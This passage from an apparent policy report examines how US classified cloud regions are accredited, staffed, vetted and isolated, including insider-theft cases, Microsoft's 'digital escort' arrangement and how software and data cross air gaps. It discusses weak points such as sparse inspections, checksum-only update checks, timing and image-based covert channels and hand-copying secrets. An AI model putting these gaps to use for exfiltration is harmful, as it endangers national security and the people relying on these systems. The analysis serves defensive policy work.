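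This accreditation lasts until a major change, and the department lists adding equipment that processes classified information as an example. Offices rarely add such equipment, but a growing cloud region may do so every week. Read literally, the rule could reopen the TEMPEST approval every time servers are delivered. Officials presumably avoid this by approving types of equipment in advance.

Searches for hidden devices are a separate service, which only teams that the US government runs or sponsors may provide. The Department of Defense doesn't require a sweep before a SCIF in the United States opens, though an accrediting official may demand one. The department has a limited number of teams and sends them first to high-threat sites. The teams keep their visits secret because a spy who heard about a sweep could switch off or remove a device. Staff are supposed to ignore the team and work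 normally, since a listening device is most likely to be active during a sensitive meeting. Anyone who finds a suspected device should leave it in place until counterintelligence officers or the sweep team advise them.

Sweeps work much better for conference rooms than for server halls. The department says that bringing in new equipment or continuing construction nullifies a sweep, and both happen in an expanding region. The number of machines is also a problem. If an adversary has altered ten of a region's 10,000 servers and a team takes apart 100 chosen at random, the team has only about a 10 percent chance of opening an altered server, and it would still have to recognize the alteration.

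### Waivers and sharing between agencies

Under ODNI's rules, only the agency's head or another designated senior official can waive a rule outright, and that person can't also be the accrediting official. The agency must report the waiver to the National Counterintelligence and Security Center within 30 days. Separating these roles keeps one person from both excusing a defect and approving the building, although both officials may work for an agency that badly wants the building open.

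In the Defense Department, a waiver request must explain why the site can't meet a rule, what else will reduce the risk and when the site will comply. Waivers normally last up to a year, and DIA reviews permanent ones annually.

Waivers also affect how many customers a region can serve. A federal regulation, eCFR's *Reciprocity of use and inspection of facilities*, requires agencies to accept each other's approval of a facility at the same security level without demanding upgrades, unless the facility has a waiver, exception or deviation. One accreditation can therefore allow many agencies to use a building. But exceeding ICD 705 also requires a waiver, so a provider that built a more secure facility, for instance to protect model weights, could lose this automatic acceptance.

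Agencies may not be sharing approvals as smoothly as the rules intend. ICD 705 required a central inventory of SCIFs in 2010. In December 2025, Congress ordered the Director of National Intelligence to plan a shared system for tracking SCIF accreditations, with guidelines for reducing duplicated work and a way for companies to follow their applications (U.S. Congress, 2025). The order suggests that the inventory had not given everyone a clear view.

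### Inspections after opening

The accrediting official or a designee must review a SCIF at least every five years, and sooner if the threat, the building or its security record warrants it. The site's security officer inspects it annually and sends the results to the accrediting official. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center requires sites to admit properly cleared inspectors without delay, and inspectors may come outside working hours in an emergency or at short notice. Between visits, the site must report changes that affect security, and the Defense Department requires these reports within 24 hours.

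An operator could replace most of its servers in the five years between mandatory reviews, with only its own staff inspecting the site during that time. Officials may visit cloud regions much more often than required, but the providers' public descriptions don't give a schedule.

If security is unsatisfactory, the official can suspend or revoke the accreditation. The occupants must then close the SCIF until they fix the problem and move all SCI to another SCIF. An office can do this with a van and some locked containers. A cloud region would have to move running systems that intelligence agencies depend on for daily work to another region with enough spare capacity. An official would presumably try almost any smaller remedy first, which makes closure a weak threat against a large region.

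### Authorizing the computer system

An authorization to operate covers matters such as who can log in, what the system records and how quickly the operator fixes software flaws. The authorizing official who signs it accepts the remaining risk for the agency. Intelligence agencies authorize systems under ICD 503, and the Defense Department uses a similar process of its own.

Both are based on NIST SP 800-53, a catalogue of more than 1,000 security controls and enhancements from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. A control can be as narrow as locking an account after several failed logins or as broad as managing risks from suppliers. Agencies first rate how much harm would follow if the system's information leaked, was changed without permission or became unavailable, and higher ratings require more controls.

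Assessors then read documents, interview staff and test the system. These methods give very different degrees of assurance. Assessors can learn from a written policy on failed logins that the operator has thought about the problem, but they have to enter a wrong password repeatedly to find out whether the system locks the account. The public can't see how much of a classified region's assessment consisted of tests.

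The authorizing official receives the assessors' report, the system's security plan and a "plan of action and milestones," which lists known weaknesses and dates for fixing them. The official can authorize a system despite these weaknesses, with or without conditions, and can also refuse authorization or withdraw it later.

For IL6, the Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs many of the department's networks, assesses the cloud service and grants a provisional authorization. "Provisional" means that the approval covers only the provider's share of the work, so each defense customer's own authorizing official must still approve whatever the customer builds on the service. The provider is responsible for the guards, the machines and the software that separates customers, while each customer is responsible for its own user accounts and settings. The provider's authorization does not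 protect a customer that leaves a database open to everyone on SIPRNet.

Customers' officials also need to read the provider's evidence, and they haven't always done so. In February 2023 the Defense Department's inspector general reported that Army, Navy, Air Force and Marine Corps officials had authorized systems to run on commercial cloud services without reviewing all the required documents on those services. The audit dealt with commercial clouds generally, so it is only indirect evidence about classified regions. But IL6 customers depend on the same two-stage approval and could easily make the same mistake of treating the provider's authorization as sufficient.

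### The 2028 deadline and its withdrawal

ICD 705 allows agencies to keep operating older SCIFs under the rules in force when they were last accredited. These SCIFs have to meet the current rules only when the agency seeks to reaccredit them, and even then the agency's head can grant a waiver. In January 2025 the Director of National Intelligence tried to end this arrangement with a memorandum requiring all SCIFs and special access facilities in the United States to meet ICD 705 by the end of 2028. According to Fisher, the Director acted because China, Russia and other adversaries had become much better at intercepting communications and getting around security systems.

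In December 2025 Congress gave each intelligence agency 180 days to estimate what compliance would cost the government. On May 4, 2026, about six weeks before those estimates were due, the National Counterintelligence and Security Center withdrew the requirement for compliance plans. The property firm Cushman & Wakefield reports that individual programs and sponsors now set the timing, and that there is no longer a single government-wide deadline. It also reports that, according to the center, the coming revision of the standard won't exempt accredited facilities. Neither memorandum seems to be public, and Cushman & Wakefield has a commercial interest in persuading contractors to keep building.

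The classified cloud regions all opened after 2010, so their owners presumably built them to ICD 705 from the start. The withdrawal matters more for older rooms at contractors and agencies, some of which may connect to the regions. An intruder who can't get into a modern server hall may find it easier to eavesdrop on an old office where people read the same data.

The revised standard could be a bigger problem for the regions themselves, because a provider might have to install shielding around thousands of running servers if the standard made it mandatory. The rules for systems could also change, since ODNI's *Intelligence Community Policy Memorandums* page has a notice that intelligence community policies are under review.

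### What NSPM-12 adds

On June 12, 2026, President Trump issued the *National Policy for the Cybersecurity of National Security Systems*, known as NSPM-12. National security systems are government systems that handle classified information or support critical military and intelligence work. The policy re-establishes the Committee on National Security Systems, whose members come from the Defense Department, the intelligence community, the White House budget office and NSA. The committee can issue binding directives to the agencies that own or operate these systems. NIST's standards are the minimum unless the committee decides otherwise.

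NSPM-12 requires little of cloud providers. It gave the committee until October 10, 2026, to ask providers for the security settings they recommend for agencies' cloud systems. The committee then decides whether to recommend those settings to the director of NSA. Better settings would help with customers' mistakes, such as the open database, but the government wouldn't learn anything new from them about a provider's buildings, staff or hardware.

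Even this request has two large exceptions. The first is for providers "supporting compartmented intelligence missions." If that phrase exempts whole companies, it could exclude all four providers, since all of them sell to intelligence agencies at the Top Secret level. The White House more likely meant only the services that support such missions. The second exception is for commercial cloud services that the CIA provides to the rest of the intelligence community. The CIA and the committee are to negotiate how to treat those services. The request may therefore have the least effect on the clouds that hold the most sensitive information.

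The committee also had until September 10, 2026, to identify changes needed in its cloud security policy and to report on how civilian agencies can obtain cloud services at each classified level, from Secret up to special access programs. The White House didn't order the committee to publish any of this work, so outsiders may never learn whether it met the deadlines.

NSPM-12 gives the director of NSA stronger powers in an emergency. If a threat to national security systems is substantial, or intelligence shows that an adversary has the ability and intent to attack them, the director may order an agency's head to take "any lawful action" to protect a system. This includes systems run for the agency by another organization, such as a cloud region. The director could, for instance, require an urgent software fix or the disconnection of a network. The order would go to the agency, which would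 then have to get the provider to act.

NSPM-12 doesn't exempt compartmented missions from emergency directives, but a general clause forbids any measure that would impede military or intelligence activities. An agency could cite that clause to resist an order to shut down a region. NSPM-12 also reduces the NSA director's power to issue standing orders. The committee decides which of the director's existing "binding operational directives" to keep as its own, and the director then rescinds them as appropriate.

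NSA may also examine national security systems for vulnerability to foreign interception, after informing the chief information officer of the agency concerned. These examinations can be more independent than accreditation, because the examiners need not work for the agency that wants the system running. NSPM-12 doesn't set a minimum number of examinations, so the value of this power depends on how often NSA uses it.

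### How much an approval proves

Officials can approve a region even when they know it falls short of a requirement. In the Defense Department, an agency head may decide not to apply a TEMPEST requirement if they accept in writing the risk of compromise. This can be sensible when the facility is needed for an urgent mission. But the decision depends on how much the agency wants the facility as well as how secure it is, so another agency with data there might have decided differently.

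Neither approval requires anyone to show that the region could resist an attacker of a particular strength on RAND's scale. An official could ask a skilled team to try to break in, and some probably do. If the team failed, that would be much stronger evidence of security than a completed checklist, though even an excellent team would have far less time and money than RAND assumes for a state's highest-priority operations.

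The results are also hard for outsiders to use, because a provider can announce an authorization without publishing the assessors' report, the waivers or the list of unfixed weaknesses. The secrecy is reasonable, since publishing them would help attackers, but a customer without access has to trust the officials who signed. The U.S. Congress wants the new tracking system for SCIFs to run on a secure or classified network as well. Its intelligence, armed services and appropriations committees will receive the plan for that system, including a way to track which facilities comply with ICD 705.

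## Who may work there and how they are vetted

After officials approve a region's building and computers, they must also approve the people who work there. Amazon Web Services calls its data center technicians its "front line in air-gapped AWS regions". They install, cable, repair and remove the server racks. A high school diploma or a basic computing certificate is enough education for the job, but applicants must be US citizens who already hold a Top Secret clearance with SCI access and a polygraph. Passwords restrict technicians less than they restrict an engineer at a keyboard, because technicians can touch the drives and cables.

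### From job offer to server hall

Technicians can't apply for a security clearance on their own. Under the federal rules for contractors, published in the eCFR, an employer has to make the request, and only for someone who needs a clearance to work on a classified contract. The employer may send the request before the technician's first day if the technician has accepted a written offer and will start within 45 days of being cleared. The rules forbid employers to build up "a cache of cleared employees," so a cloud provider can't request clearances for technicians in the hope of winning a contract later.

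The technician proves their citizenship with original documents, gives fingerprints and fills in Standard Form 86, a long questionnaire that covers past homes and jobs, relatives, foreign contacts, debts, drug use and arrests. The company's security officer may use the answers only to check that the form is complete.

Investigators then check the answers against criminal, credit and other records, and may interview the technician and people who know them. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) does about 95 percent of the government's background investigations, according to *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO.

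An adjudicator reads the results and decides whether to grant access. Federal guidelines on eCFR call for examining "a sufficient period of a person's life" to make that decision. Large debts and close relatives abroad matter because a foreign service could use them to pressure the person. This method works best on people whose past contains warning signs, and it provides little evidence about someone with a clean record who turns disloyal five years into the job.

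Before seeing anything classified, a technician signs a nondisclosure agreement in front of a witness and attends a security briefing. Access to sensitive compartmented information (SCI) requires separate approval from the agency that controls the information. If the agency approves, a security officer briefs the technician on the compartments the job involves and has them sign another secrecy agreement. Officials call this step indoctrination.

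Some agencies also require a polygraph, which records breathing, sweating and blood pressure while an examiner asks questions. An Amazon job ad for air-gapped regions requires the test before hiring, while a 2026 Amazon Web Services ad for a new site in Virginia lets technicians take it after they start. Technicians who work for more than one agency must also obtain a clearance from each.

The polygraph is a weak filter. In *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), the National Research Council imagined testing 10,000 employees, ten of whom were spies. If examiners set the test to catch eight of the spies, about 1,600 innocent people would also fail. If they set it to fail only about 40 innocent people, eight of the spies would pass. These figures don't account for applicants whom the test may frighten into confessing or withdrawing.

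After all this, the site's security staff can put the technician on the access list and issue a card and PIN. The technician may then enter the server hall without an escort.

Foreigners are almost entirely barred. An agency can grant a non-citizen limited access if they have a rare skill that it urgently needs, but never to Top Secret or intelligence information. Taken literally, this rule would keep a foreign arms inspector out of a Top Secret region.

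### Waiting times and the size of the workforce

From January to March 2026, the fastest 90% of cases in the tier that includes Top Secret took an average of 148 days from start to finish, against a target of 75. In the tier that includes Secret, the fastest 90% took an average of 85 days, against a target of 40. These figures come from the *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) by the Performance Accountability Council, the interagency group in charge of reforming the vetting process.

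Contractors wait longer, at least on the new measure that counts every case. ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site, reports DCSA's 2026 averages as 243 days for a first Top Secret clearance and 197 for Secret. The Top Secret figure breaks down into 20 days to start the case, 97 to investigate and 126, more than half the total, to adjudicate.

Older figures don't reliably show whether vetting has become faster. GAO found errors in 36 of the 42 timeliness statistics it checked for one quarter of 2024. Most came from DCSA, which had excluded the slowest tenth of cases overall and then the slowest times within each phase. The government's published times for 2020 to 2024 were therefore too short.

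About 80 percent of people going through vetting start work before the final decision, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026), though only about half of agencies had supplied data. These workers get a preliminary decision based on a clean form, fingerprints and a few quick checks. The figure covers all kinds of government jobs, and starting work doesn't in itself give someone access to classified information. But contractors' staff can get temporary access to Top Secret information, normally for up to a year, if nothing adverse has turned up. For SCI, the controlling agency decides whether temporary access is acceptable.

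About 5.5 million people were eligible for access to classified information in early fiscal year 2026, according to Defense Department data reported by ClearanceJobs, but only 2.2 to 2.4 million were in jobs that used it. The rest include people who have left such jobs but whose eligibility hasn't lapsed. The count also omits four intelligence agencies, including NSA. If a cloud provider can't find staff, it is probably because few of these people have the right skills, SCI access and a polygraph and also live near the site.

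### Vetting after the first day

Until recently, investigators reinvestigated cleared people only about every five years. DCSA ended those reinvestigations at the end of June 2026, with a few exceptions, and now relies on continuous vetting. Computers check criminal, financial and other records and alert security staff if, for example, the police arrest a technician. About 984,000 contractor employees are enrolled in DCSA's system.

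An alert is useful only if someone follows it up, and the number awaiting further investigation tripled in one quarter of 2026, from 9,000 to 27,000. Contractors told DCSA that they did not know when it would settle the cases and that some of the people with open alerts were still working in trusted positions. The Performance Accountability Council rated its own progress on managing risk as "poor," partly because improvements to continuous vetting were late.

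Employers also have to watch their own staff. Each cleared company must run an insider threat program, report damaging information about cleared employees to the government, and tell the FBI about possible espionage or sabotage. An employee can't easily win a defamation suit over such a report, because courts have protected companies that make required reports. This protection should make managers more willing to report a colleague on evidence short of proof, although the rules forbid reports based on rumor.

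### The company's own clearance

A technician can use a clearance only at a company that has a facility clearance, which is a decision that the business itself may have access to classified information. A company can't apply for one itself, so an agency or an already cleared contractor has to sponsor it. The company must be organized under US law, have a record of lawful conduct, and put cleared people in charge of the business, its security and its insider threat program.

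Other senior managers can be formally excluded from access to classified information instead of being cleared, so a cloud company's directors may be unable to find out what its classified region holds. Companies are also not allowed to advertise a facility clearance, which could be why the providers market their system authorizations instead.

Officials also examine foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI). The company declares its foreign shareholders, debts, income and contracts on a form. Officials then judge whether a foreign interest could use its power over the company to reach secrets or disrupt classified work. They consider how much the foreign interest owns, whether a government stands behind it, and that country's record of spying on the United States. If the problem is a loan or too much foreign income, the company may have to change the contract or find other customers.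 If it is ownership, the remedy depends on how much control the owner has:

| Foreign owner's position | Usual remedy | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Shares, but no right to a board seat | Board resolution | The board certifies every year that the owner is kept away from secrets |
| A board seat, but not control | Security control agreement | At least one cleared US citizen joins the board as an outside director |
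| Control | Special security agreement | The owner keeps a minority voice on the board; Top Secret, SCI and SAP work usually needs a separate national-interest finding |
| Control, with the owner giving up its vote | Voting trust or proxy agreement | Cleared US citizens vote the shares, and the company may do any classified work |

Every arrangement except the board resolution also requires a permanent security committee of the board and a plan to separate the company's electronic communications from its foreign owner's. Officials meet with the committee at least once a year.

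DCSA aims to finish vetting 90 percent of companies within 14 days of receiving their paperwork, and to put any FOCI remedy in place within 45 days on average. In May 2026 the Defense Department proposed extending FOCI reviews to most unclassified contracts above $5 million, which would cover more than 37,000 entities, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

FOCI reviews would presumably be less of a problem for Amazon or Microsoft than for a young AI company that depends on a foreign investor or lender. But these reviews look at owners and creditors, so a company can pass even if its engineers work in the country the government fears most, as Microsoft's case later showed.

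### Working inside

Oracle says everyone in its classified operations centers has a Top Secret clearance with SCI access. Engineers there can manage servers over the network, so only some staff need to enter the data halls. An uncleared specialist, such as someone repairing a cooling unit, must have an escort.

Under the need-to-know principle, even cleared staff are supposed to learn only what their work requires. A technician can replace a faulty server without learning which agency uses it or what it holds. Oracle goes further and says its employees never have access to customers' content. Encryption can largely prevent access to data stored on a drive, but a running server has to decrypt data to work on it, and an administrator who controls the server may find a way to read it. Oracle doesn't publish evidence that would let an outsider test its claim.

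A two-person rule gives stronger protection by requiring two authorized people to act together, for example to enter a hall or change a critical setting, so that one disloyal employee can't do it alone. Suppose, purely for illustration, that one cleared employee in 1,000 would help a foreign intelligence service. A region with 500 staff would have about a 39 percent chance of employing at least one such person, but the chance that a randomly chosen pair were both disloyal would be about one in a million. Real pairs are less safe than that, since friends may cover for each other and a bored partner may stop watching.

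NIST's catalogue of controls includes a version of this rule, called dual authorization. It isn't in the standard set, even for high-risk systems, but officials can add it. Neither Amazon's job ads nor Oracle's descriptions mention such a rule, so outsiders can't tell how common it is in classified regions.

Logs record who entered a room or ran a command. They can deter theft and help investigators afterward, but they help stop a theft only if a person or program reads them in time. They need to be stored where the people they record can't delete them.

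### What past insiders could reach

Edward Snowden was a systems administrator for contractors at an NSA site in Hawaii. The House intelligence committee concluded in 2016 that he took about 1.5 million documents, starting in the summer of 2012. He left for Hong Kong in May 2013, and the public learned of the theft in June, when newspapers began publishing. His clearance was valid throughout. A better background check might have raised doubts about him, but the loss was so large because one administrator could copy so much without a second person's approval. NSA's director announced a two-person rule for administrators that June.

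CIA managers correctly identified Joshua Schulte, who wrote hacking tools for the agency, as a problem employee but failed to cut off his access. They took away some of his administrator rights after a feud at work. He got back into the system and copied its backups one evening in April 2016. The CIA learned of the loss almost 11 months later, when WikiLeaks began publishing the files. An internal CIA review found that staff shared administrator passwords and that the agency had no effective controls on removable drives. It also concluded that the CIA might still not have known about the theft if the thief had quietly given the files to a foreign state.

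Jack Teixeira, a junior technician in the Massachusetts Air National Guard, maintained computer networks at an intelligence unit. He could read Top Secret reports that had nothing to do with his job, and for more than a year he posted classified material to an online chat group. Supervisors caught him taking notes on intelligence in September 2022 and warned him again the next month. Investigators identified him only after the documents spread across the internet in April 2023. The Air Force inspector general found that some members of his unit had known of suspicious behavior and hadn't fully reported it. Continuous vetting of police and bank records wouldn't have detected that he was reading unrelated reports at work, but limits on what he could open would have reduced the damage even with the same careless supervisors.

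Two cases that reached court in 2025 involved foreign states directly. Jinchao Wei, a US Navy sailor with a clearance, sold ship manuals and other information to a Chinese intelligence officer over about 18 months for some $12,000. Agents arrested him in August 2023, and a jury convicted him of espionage in August 2025. His handler approached him after he joined the Navy, so the check he passed on entry couldn't have revealed the relationship. Small payments spread over many months are also hard to spot in a financial check.

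In May 2025 the FBI arrested Nathan Laatsch, a computer specialist at the Defense Intelligence Agency who worked in the division that looks for insider threats. Prosecutors accused him of offering secrets to a friendly foreign government, copying them by hand over about three days and carrying the notes out in his clothes. The FBI had received a tip in March, and an agent posed as an official of that government. Blocking removable drives doesn't stop someone from copying secrets by hand, but it limits how much they can take. A person can write out a few pages of intelligence but not the weights of an AI model, which fill many gigabytes.

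All five had passed the government's checks. They are a skewed sample, because leakers who publish are easier to discover than careful spies, who may never be caught. A region's designer is safer assuming that vetting will reduce the number of disloyal staff but not eliminate them, so access rules have to limit what those who remain can take.

### The digital escorts

In July 2025 ProPublica reported that Microsoft was using engineers in China to help maintain the Defense Department's cloud systems. Because the department had citizenship rules for people who handled sensitive data, the engineers gave instructions to a "digital escort," a US citizen with a clearance, who logged in and entered the commands. Microsoft had devised this arrangement about a decade earlier, after department officials raised concerns about its foreign employees.

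The affected systems were at Impact Levels 4 and 5, which hold sensitive but unclassified information, including material that supports military operations. ProPublica didn't report the practice at the Secret or Top Secret level, and Microsoft says that cleared US citizens operate its Secret regions. The affair is evidence about Microsoft's conduct and the department's oversight, not a known breach of a classified region.

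The escorts often knew much less about the systems than the engineers they supervised. Matthew Erickson, a former Microsoft engineer, told ProPublica that if someone ran a harmful script under an innocent name, the escorts "would have no idea". Pradeep Nair, a former Microsoft vice president who said he had helped develop the escort arrangement, said that audit logs and other safeguards could reveal problems. The logs can do so only if the person reading them understands the commands better than the escort did. ProPublica didn't report that anyone had used the arrangement to steal data.

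Microsoft said it had told the government about the escorts. But the security plan it gave the Defense Department in 2025 didn't mention its operations in China or any foreign engineers, according to ProPublica, which obtained a copy. An authorizing official who relied on this plan would have had no reason to ask who supplied the escorts' commands.

Microsoft announced within days that it would stop using engineers in China for Defense Department clouds. It also had engineers in India and the European Union working on these clouds. Pete Hegseth, who heads the department, wrote that foreign engineers from any country should "NEVER" maintain or access its systems. But a month later the department told ProPublica that escorted foreign engineers might be an acceptable risk, depending partly on their country.

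ProPublica reported that the department opened an investigation and then barred cloud vendors from using staff in China on its systems. The department's new rules still allow escorted engineers from countries it doesn't regard as adversaries, but the escorts must understand the work, and vendors must keep detailed logs. In December 2025 Congress passed a law banning access from China and other adversary countries. Microsoft had also used foreign engineers on cloud systems for civilian agencies, including the Justice and Treasury departments.

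The escorts met the citizenship and clearance rules but still couldn't do the job those rules were meant to ensure, because a clearance is a judgment about whether someone is trustworthy, not whether they can recognize an attack. Staff in a fully cleared region can likewise miss an attack when they install software that uncleared engineers wrote elsewhere.

### What only a government can do

A private company can check references, criminal records and credit reports, but it can't search CIA or FBI files to see whether an applicant's friend is a known intelligence officer. A 1988 federal law bars most private employers from using polygraphs to screen staff. Employment law also generally forbids preferring citizens to permanent residents unless a law or government contract requires it. The SL5 draft standard proposes a private substitute for clearances, but a company that adopted it would still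 lack these powers. Rejected applicants could also sue the company, whereas courts rarely second-guess the government's refusal of a clearance.

Only the government can prosecute. The heaviest charges are for defense secrets, and someone who gives them to a foreign state can face life in prison. Ordinary model weights would more likely count as trade secrets, and stealing those carries at most 15 years in prison per count, even if the thief meant to benefit a foreign government. In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage under trade-secret law for taking files about the company's AI chips and software to benefit China. In either case, the threat of prison depends on catching the thief before they leave the country, which did not happen with Snowden, who has lived in Russia since 2013.

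## How the network is isolated and how software gets in

The people who run a classified region hold clearances, but most of the engineers who write its software don't. Cloud companies develop their products mainly for ordinary customers and then must move each new version across the air gap. Someone who tampered with the software on the way could reach machines that nobody can attack over the internet.

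### Connections to government networks

Under Defense Department rules, an IL6 cloud is a closed section of SIPRNet, the Secret network. Its processing, storage and management networks may connect only to SIPRNet, according to Microsoft's *Department of Defense (DoD) Impact Level 6 (IL6)*. Administrators use the management network to start, stop and repair machines. If they could reach it from the provider's ordinary offices, an intruder there could too, and isolating the customers' data would achieve little.

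The rules for separating customers within the region are looser. Providers must run federal work on separate machines from non-federal work, but they may separate federal customers from one another with software alone. A flaw in that software could let an intruder move from one agency's systems to another's without crossing an air gap.

Each defense customer needs approval from the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA) for its own SIPRNet connection, according to ATO Pathways' *For Impact Level 6, the Mission Owner must process connection approval*. No equivalent public rulebook covers Top Secret clouds. DISA's *Cloud Service Provider (CSP) Security Requirements Guide (SRG)* (2025) covers classifications only up to Secret and refers anything higher to other policies. The providers' descriptions are almost the only public information about links to JWICS, the Top Secret intelligence network.

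Many people can connect to a region from far away, and each terminal they use is a possible way past the air gap. According to AWS, the Navy set up a virtual desktop in 2020 that lets any SIPRNet terminal connect to the Navy's part of Amazon's Secret region. AWS also announced that Westway, which rents out secure rooms, offers contractors ready-made links to Amazon's Top Secret cloud from sites in Virginia, Missouri and Colorado.

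### Protecting the lines

Fiber lines between regions and customers can run for hundreds of miles across land that the government doesn't control. Guards can't watch all of it, so devices at each end encrypt the traffic, and someone who taps the line gets only scrambled data. The traditional method is Type 1 encryption, which uses equipment that NSA has certified for classified information.

NSA also allows commercial encryption under its Commercial Solutions for Classified program. The user encrypts the data in two independent layers, using products that NSA has approved. An attacker who finds a flaw in one layer still has to break the other, though the second layer adds less protection if both products share the same faulty component.

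On short runs, such as between two buildings on a base, an operator may send classified data unencrypted through a protected distribution system. This is a cable that runs inside a sealed metal pipe or has an alarm, and staff inspect it for signs of tampering. The four cloud providers don't publish which of these methods they use on which lines.

Encryption lets classified data share commercial fiber with ordinary traffic, so separation on a long line may depend more on encryption than on physical distance. Encryption doesn't hide when the two ends communicate or how much they send. It also doesn't help if an attacker controls a computer at either end, because the encryption device encrypts the attacker's traffic along with everyone else's.

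### Data diodes and guards

Any connection between networks of different classification needs a cross-domain solution. AWS (2024) describes the simplest type, a data diode, as a single strand of optical fiber with a transmitter at one end and a receiver at the other. The receiving end has no transmitter, so data can't travel back, whatever software an attacker has installed.

Computers normally confirm that they have received each piece of a file, but a confirmation can't travel back through a one-way data diode. The sender may therefore transmit extra copies or error-correcting data, and someone inside the isolated network has to check that the file is complete.

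A diode that only lets data into a region prevents secrets from leaving through that connection, but malware can enter through it as easily as a genuine update. For two-way traffic, operators use a data guard, a specially secured server with a separate network card for each side. The guard scans for viruses, examines the content and keeps a log. It should block anything suspicious or unfamiliar.

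Guards work best on simple data. A guard can check that a weather report contains only plausible temperatures and wind speeds, but no general method can establish everything a compiled program will do. Compiled programs are also the imports a cloud region needs most, and Amazon's cross-domain service, AWS Diode, can carry them. The service's name suggests one-way hardware, but AWS doesn't specify whether it uses any.

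*DISA Citadel receives cross-domain solution authorization, extends software transfer capability to customers* (Mohseni, 2025) reports that DISA uses Amazon's cross-domain system to connect the unclassified and Secret halves of its software-building service. Staff previously had to burn files onto CDs and carry them across. Automated transfer is faster and can apply the same checks every time, but it also speeds the delivery of any tampered file that passes them. The link also shows that a system described as "connected only to SIPRNet" may still have an approved cross-domain device.

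### How an update gets in

None of the four providers has published the full route that software takes into its large regions. Google Cloud's *Update and patch device* gives the most detail, but it describes the company's small portable appliance.

Google builds and signs the software package. A digital signature is a code made with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the package hasn't changed since Google signed it. The operator downloads the package to a laptop, together with a signed list of its software components, and checks the signature. The operator then copies everything to a USB drive and carries it to a machine inside the air-gapped environment, where a second check should detect any change made on the way.

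An administrator with special permissions then starts the upgrade. One command updates the appliance's management software, services, operating systems, network switch and storage, including firmware (the low-level code that controls the hardware). A single malicious package could therefore compromise almost the whole appliance.

The second check works only if the operator already has a public key they can trust. If the key arrives on the same USB drive as the package, someone who altered the package could have replaced the key too. For Google's larger air-gapped cloud, *About Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped* also calls for a portable drive and a checksum, a short number calculated from the file. A checksum detects a damaged copy, but it detects deliberate tampering only if the correct number arrives by a safer route.

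Oracle brings updates into its regions through cross-domain solutions. A careful operator would scan each package for malware and test it on a few machines before installing it everywhere, but the providers don't say how much of this they do.

If an update fails, the cleared staff can't let the update's developers log in to investigate. Even the error log may contain classified information, which someone has to remove before the log can leave the region. The staff presumably try to reproduce the fault on an unclassified copy of the system, or ask a colleague who knows the code and has a clearance. This slows repairs, including fixes for security flaws. Once a provider releases a fix to the public, attackers can compare the old and new versions to find the flaw, and a region that hasn't installed the fix remains vulnerable to anyone already on its network.

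Some software also comes from companies other than the cloud providers. When AWS opened its marketplace in the Secret region, customers could choose from 170 products by 30 outside vendors. Each vendor has its own engineers and build systems, which may be easier for an attacker to compromise than Amazon's.

### How data gets out

Oracle says data can leave its regions only after the customer has authorized it and someone has removed anything that must stay behind. Finding all of that material is difficult because a document may still contain deleted text, and malware could hide data in tiny color changes in a photograph. Converting files to a plain format removes much of this hidden data, but a human reviewer can easily miss what remains.

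Even the confirmations that a computer sends back when it receives a file can leak information, since malware can vary the delay between them to encode a message. In the 1990s the US Naval Research Laboratory designed a device called the Pump, which partly randomizes those delays. A diode avoids the problem entirely because it carries no confirmations.

Removable drives are a problem both when they enter a classified network and when they leave it. Military rules generally treat a writable drive as classified once someone has plugged it into a classified computer, so it may not go back to an unclassified one, but this works only if everyone follows the rule.

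### Fewer services and later versions

Customers of the classified regions get fewer products than ordinary customers. AWS's *DoD CC SRG*, an undated list of services approved for defense work, has 79 entries approved at IL6 in the Secret region and 170 approved at the lowest level in Amazon's public US regions. The list omits public services for which Amazon hasn't sought defense approval.

Some of the missing services, such as the one that speeds up public websites, would be useless without the internet. But the Secret region also lacks IL6 approval for Amazon's translation, transcription and image-recognition services, which are approved for sensitive unclassified work.

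Google's list is shorter but uses broader categories. Google Cloud's *DoD compliance scope for Distributed Cloud air-gapped*, last reviewed on April 20, 2026, lists 24 components covered by the product's IL6 approval.

Microsoft counted 73 services in its Secret cloud and more than 60 in its Top Secret cloud in August 2021. In January 2025, it announced approval for 26 more Top Secret products (Microsoft, 2025), which would bring that total to at least 86 if it withdrew none. Its public cloud now has more than 200 products. Oracle claims to offer the same services in its classified regions as in its public ones, but it hasn't published a list that would let outsiders check.

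Established products can reach classified regions years after their commercial launch. Amazon launched DataSync, a file-transfer service, in November 2018 and announced it for the Secret region in May 2025, six and a half years later (AWS, 2025). Amazon's Network Firewall took almost five years, from November 2020 to August 2025.

AI models now reach the classified clouds much sooner. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, and Microsoft's Top Secret cloud had approval to offer it about eight months later, in January 2025, according to DefenseScoop. Microsoft's *gpt-5.2* page dates the public version of GPT-5.2 to December 11, 2025. Microsoft's *Announcing GPT-5.2 Availability in Azure for U.S. Government Secret and Top Secret* (2026) reports that the model was available in the Secret and Top Secret clouds by January 15, 2026, five weeks later.

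The air gap explains only part of the delay. Microsoft's OpenAI service received approval for sensitive unclassified defense work only in September 2024, and at IL6 in February 2025, according to Microsoft (2025). About half of the wait after GPT-4o's release had passed before the service had approval even for that unclassified work. The five-week delay hasn't become routine, either. GPT-5.6 reached the unclassified government cloud on September 9, 2026, but by then Microsoft had announced nothing newer than GPT-5.2 for the classified clouds on its *Azure Government* blog.

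Microsoft moved the weights of GPT-5.2, a leading AI model, into a Top Secret cloud within weeks, and it credits customer demand for the speed. Whatever route it used can evidently carry very large files when demand is strong enough.

### agent.btz

In 2008 a worm later named agent.btz infected US military networks. William Lynn, then deputy secretary of defense, disclosed the attack in *Foreign Affairs* in 2010. According to Lynn, a foreign intelligence agency had put the worm on a flash drive, and someone plugged the drive into a military laptop at a base in the Middle East. The worm spread from the laptop to a US Central Command network, and then through both classified and unclassified systems.

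The worm copied itself between computers and removable drives, so staff who used those drives to move files between networks spread it. The *Washington Post* reported in 2011 that NSA analysts had noticed the worm on SIPRNet in October 2008, trying to contact an outside controller, and that it had also reached JWICS.

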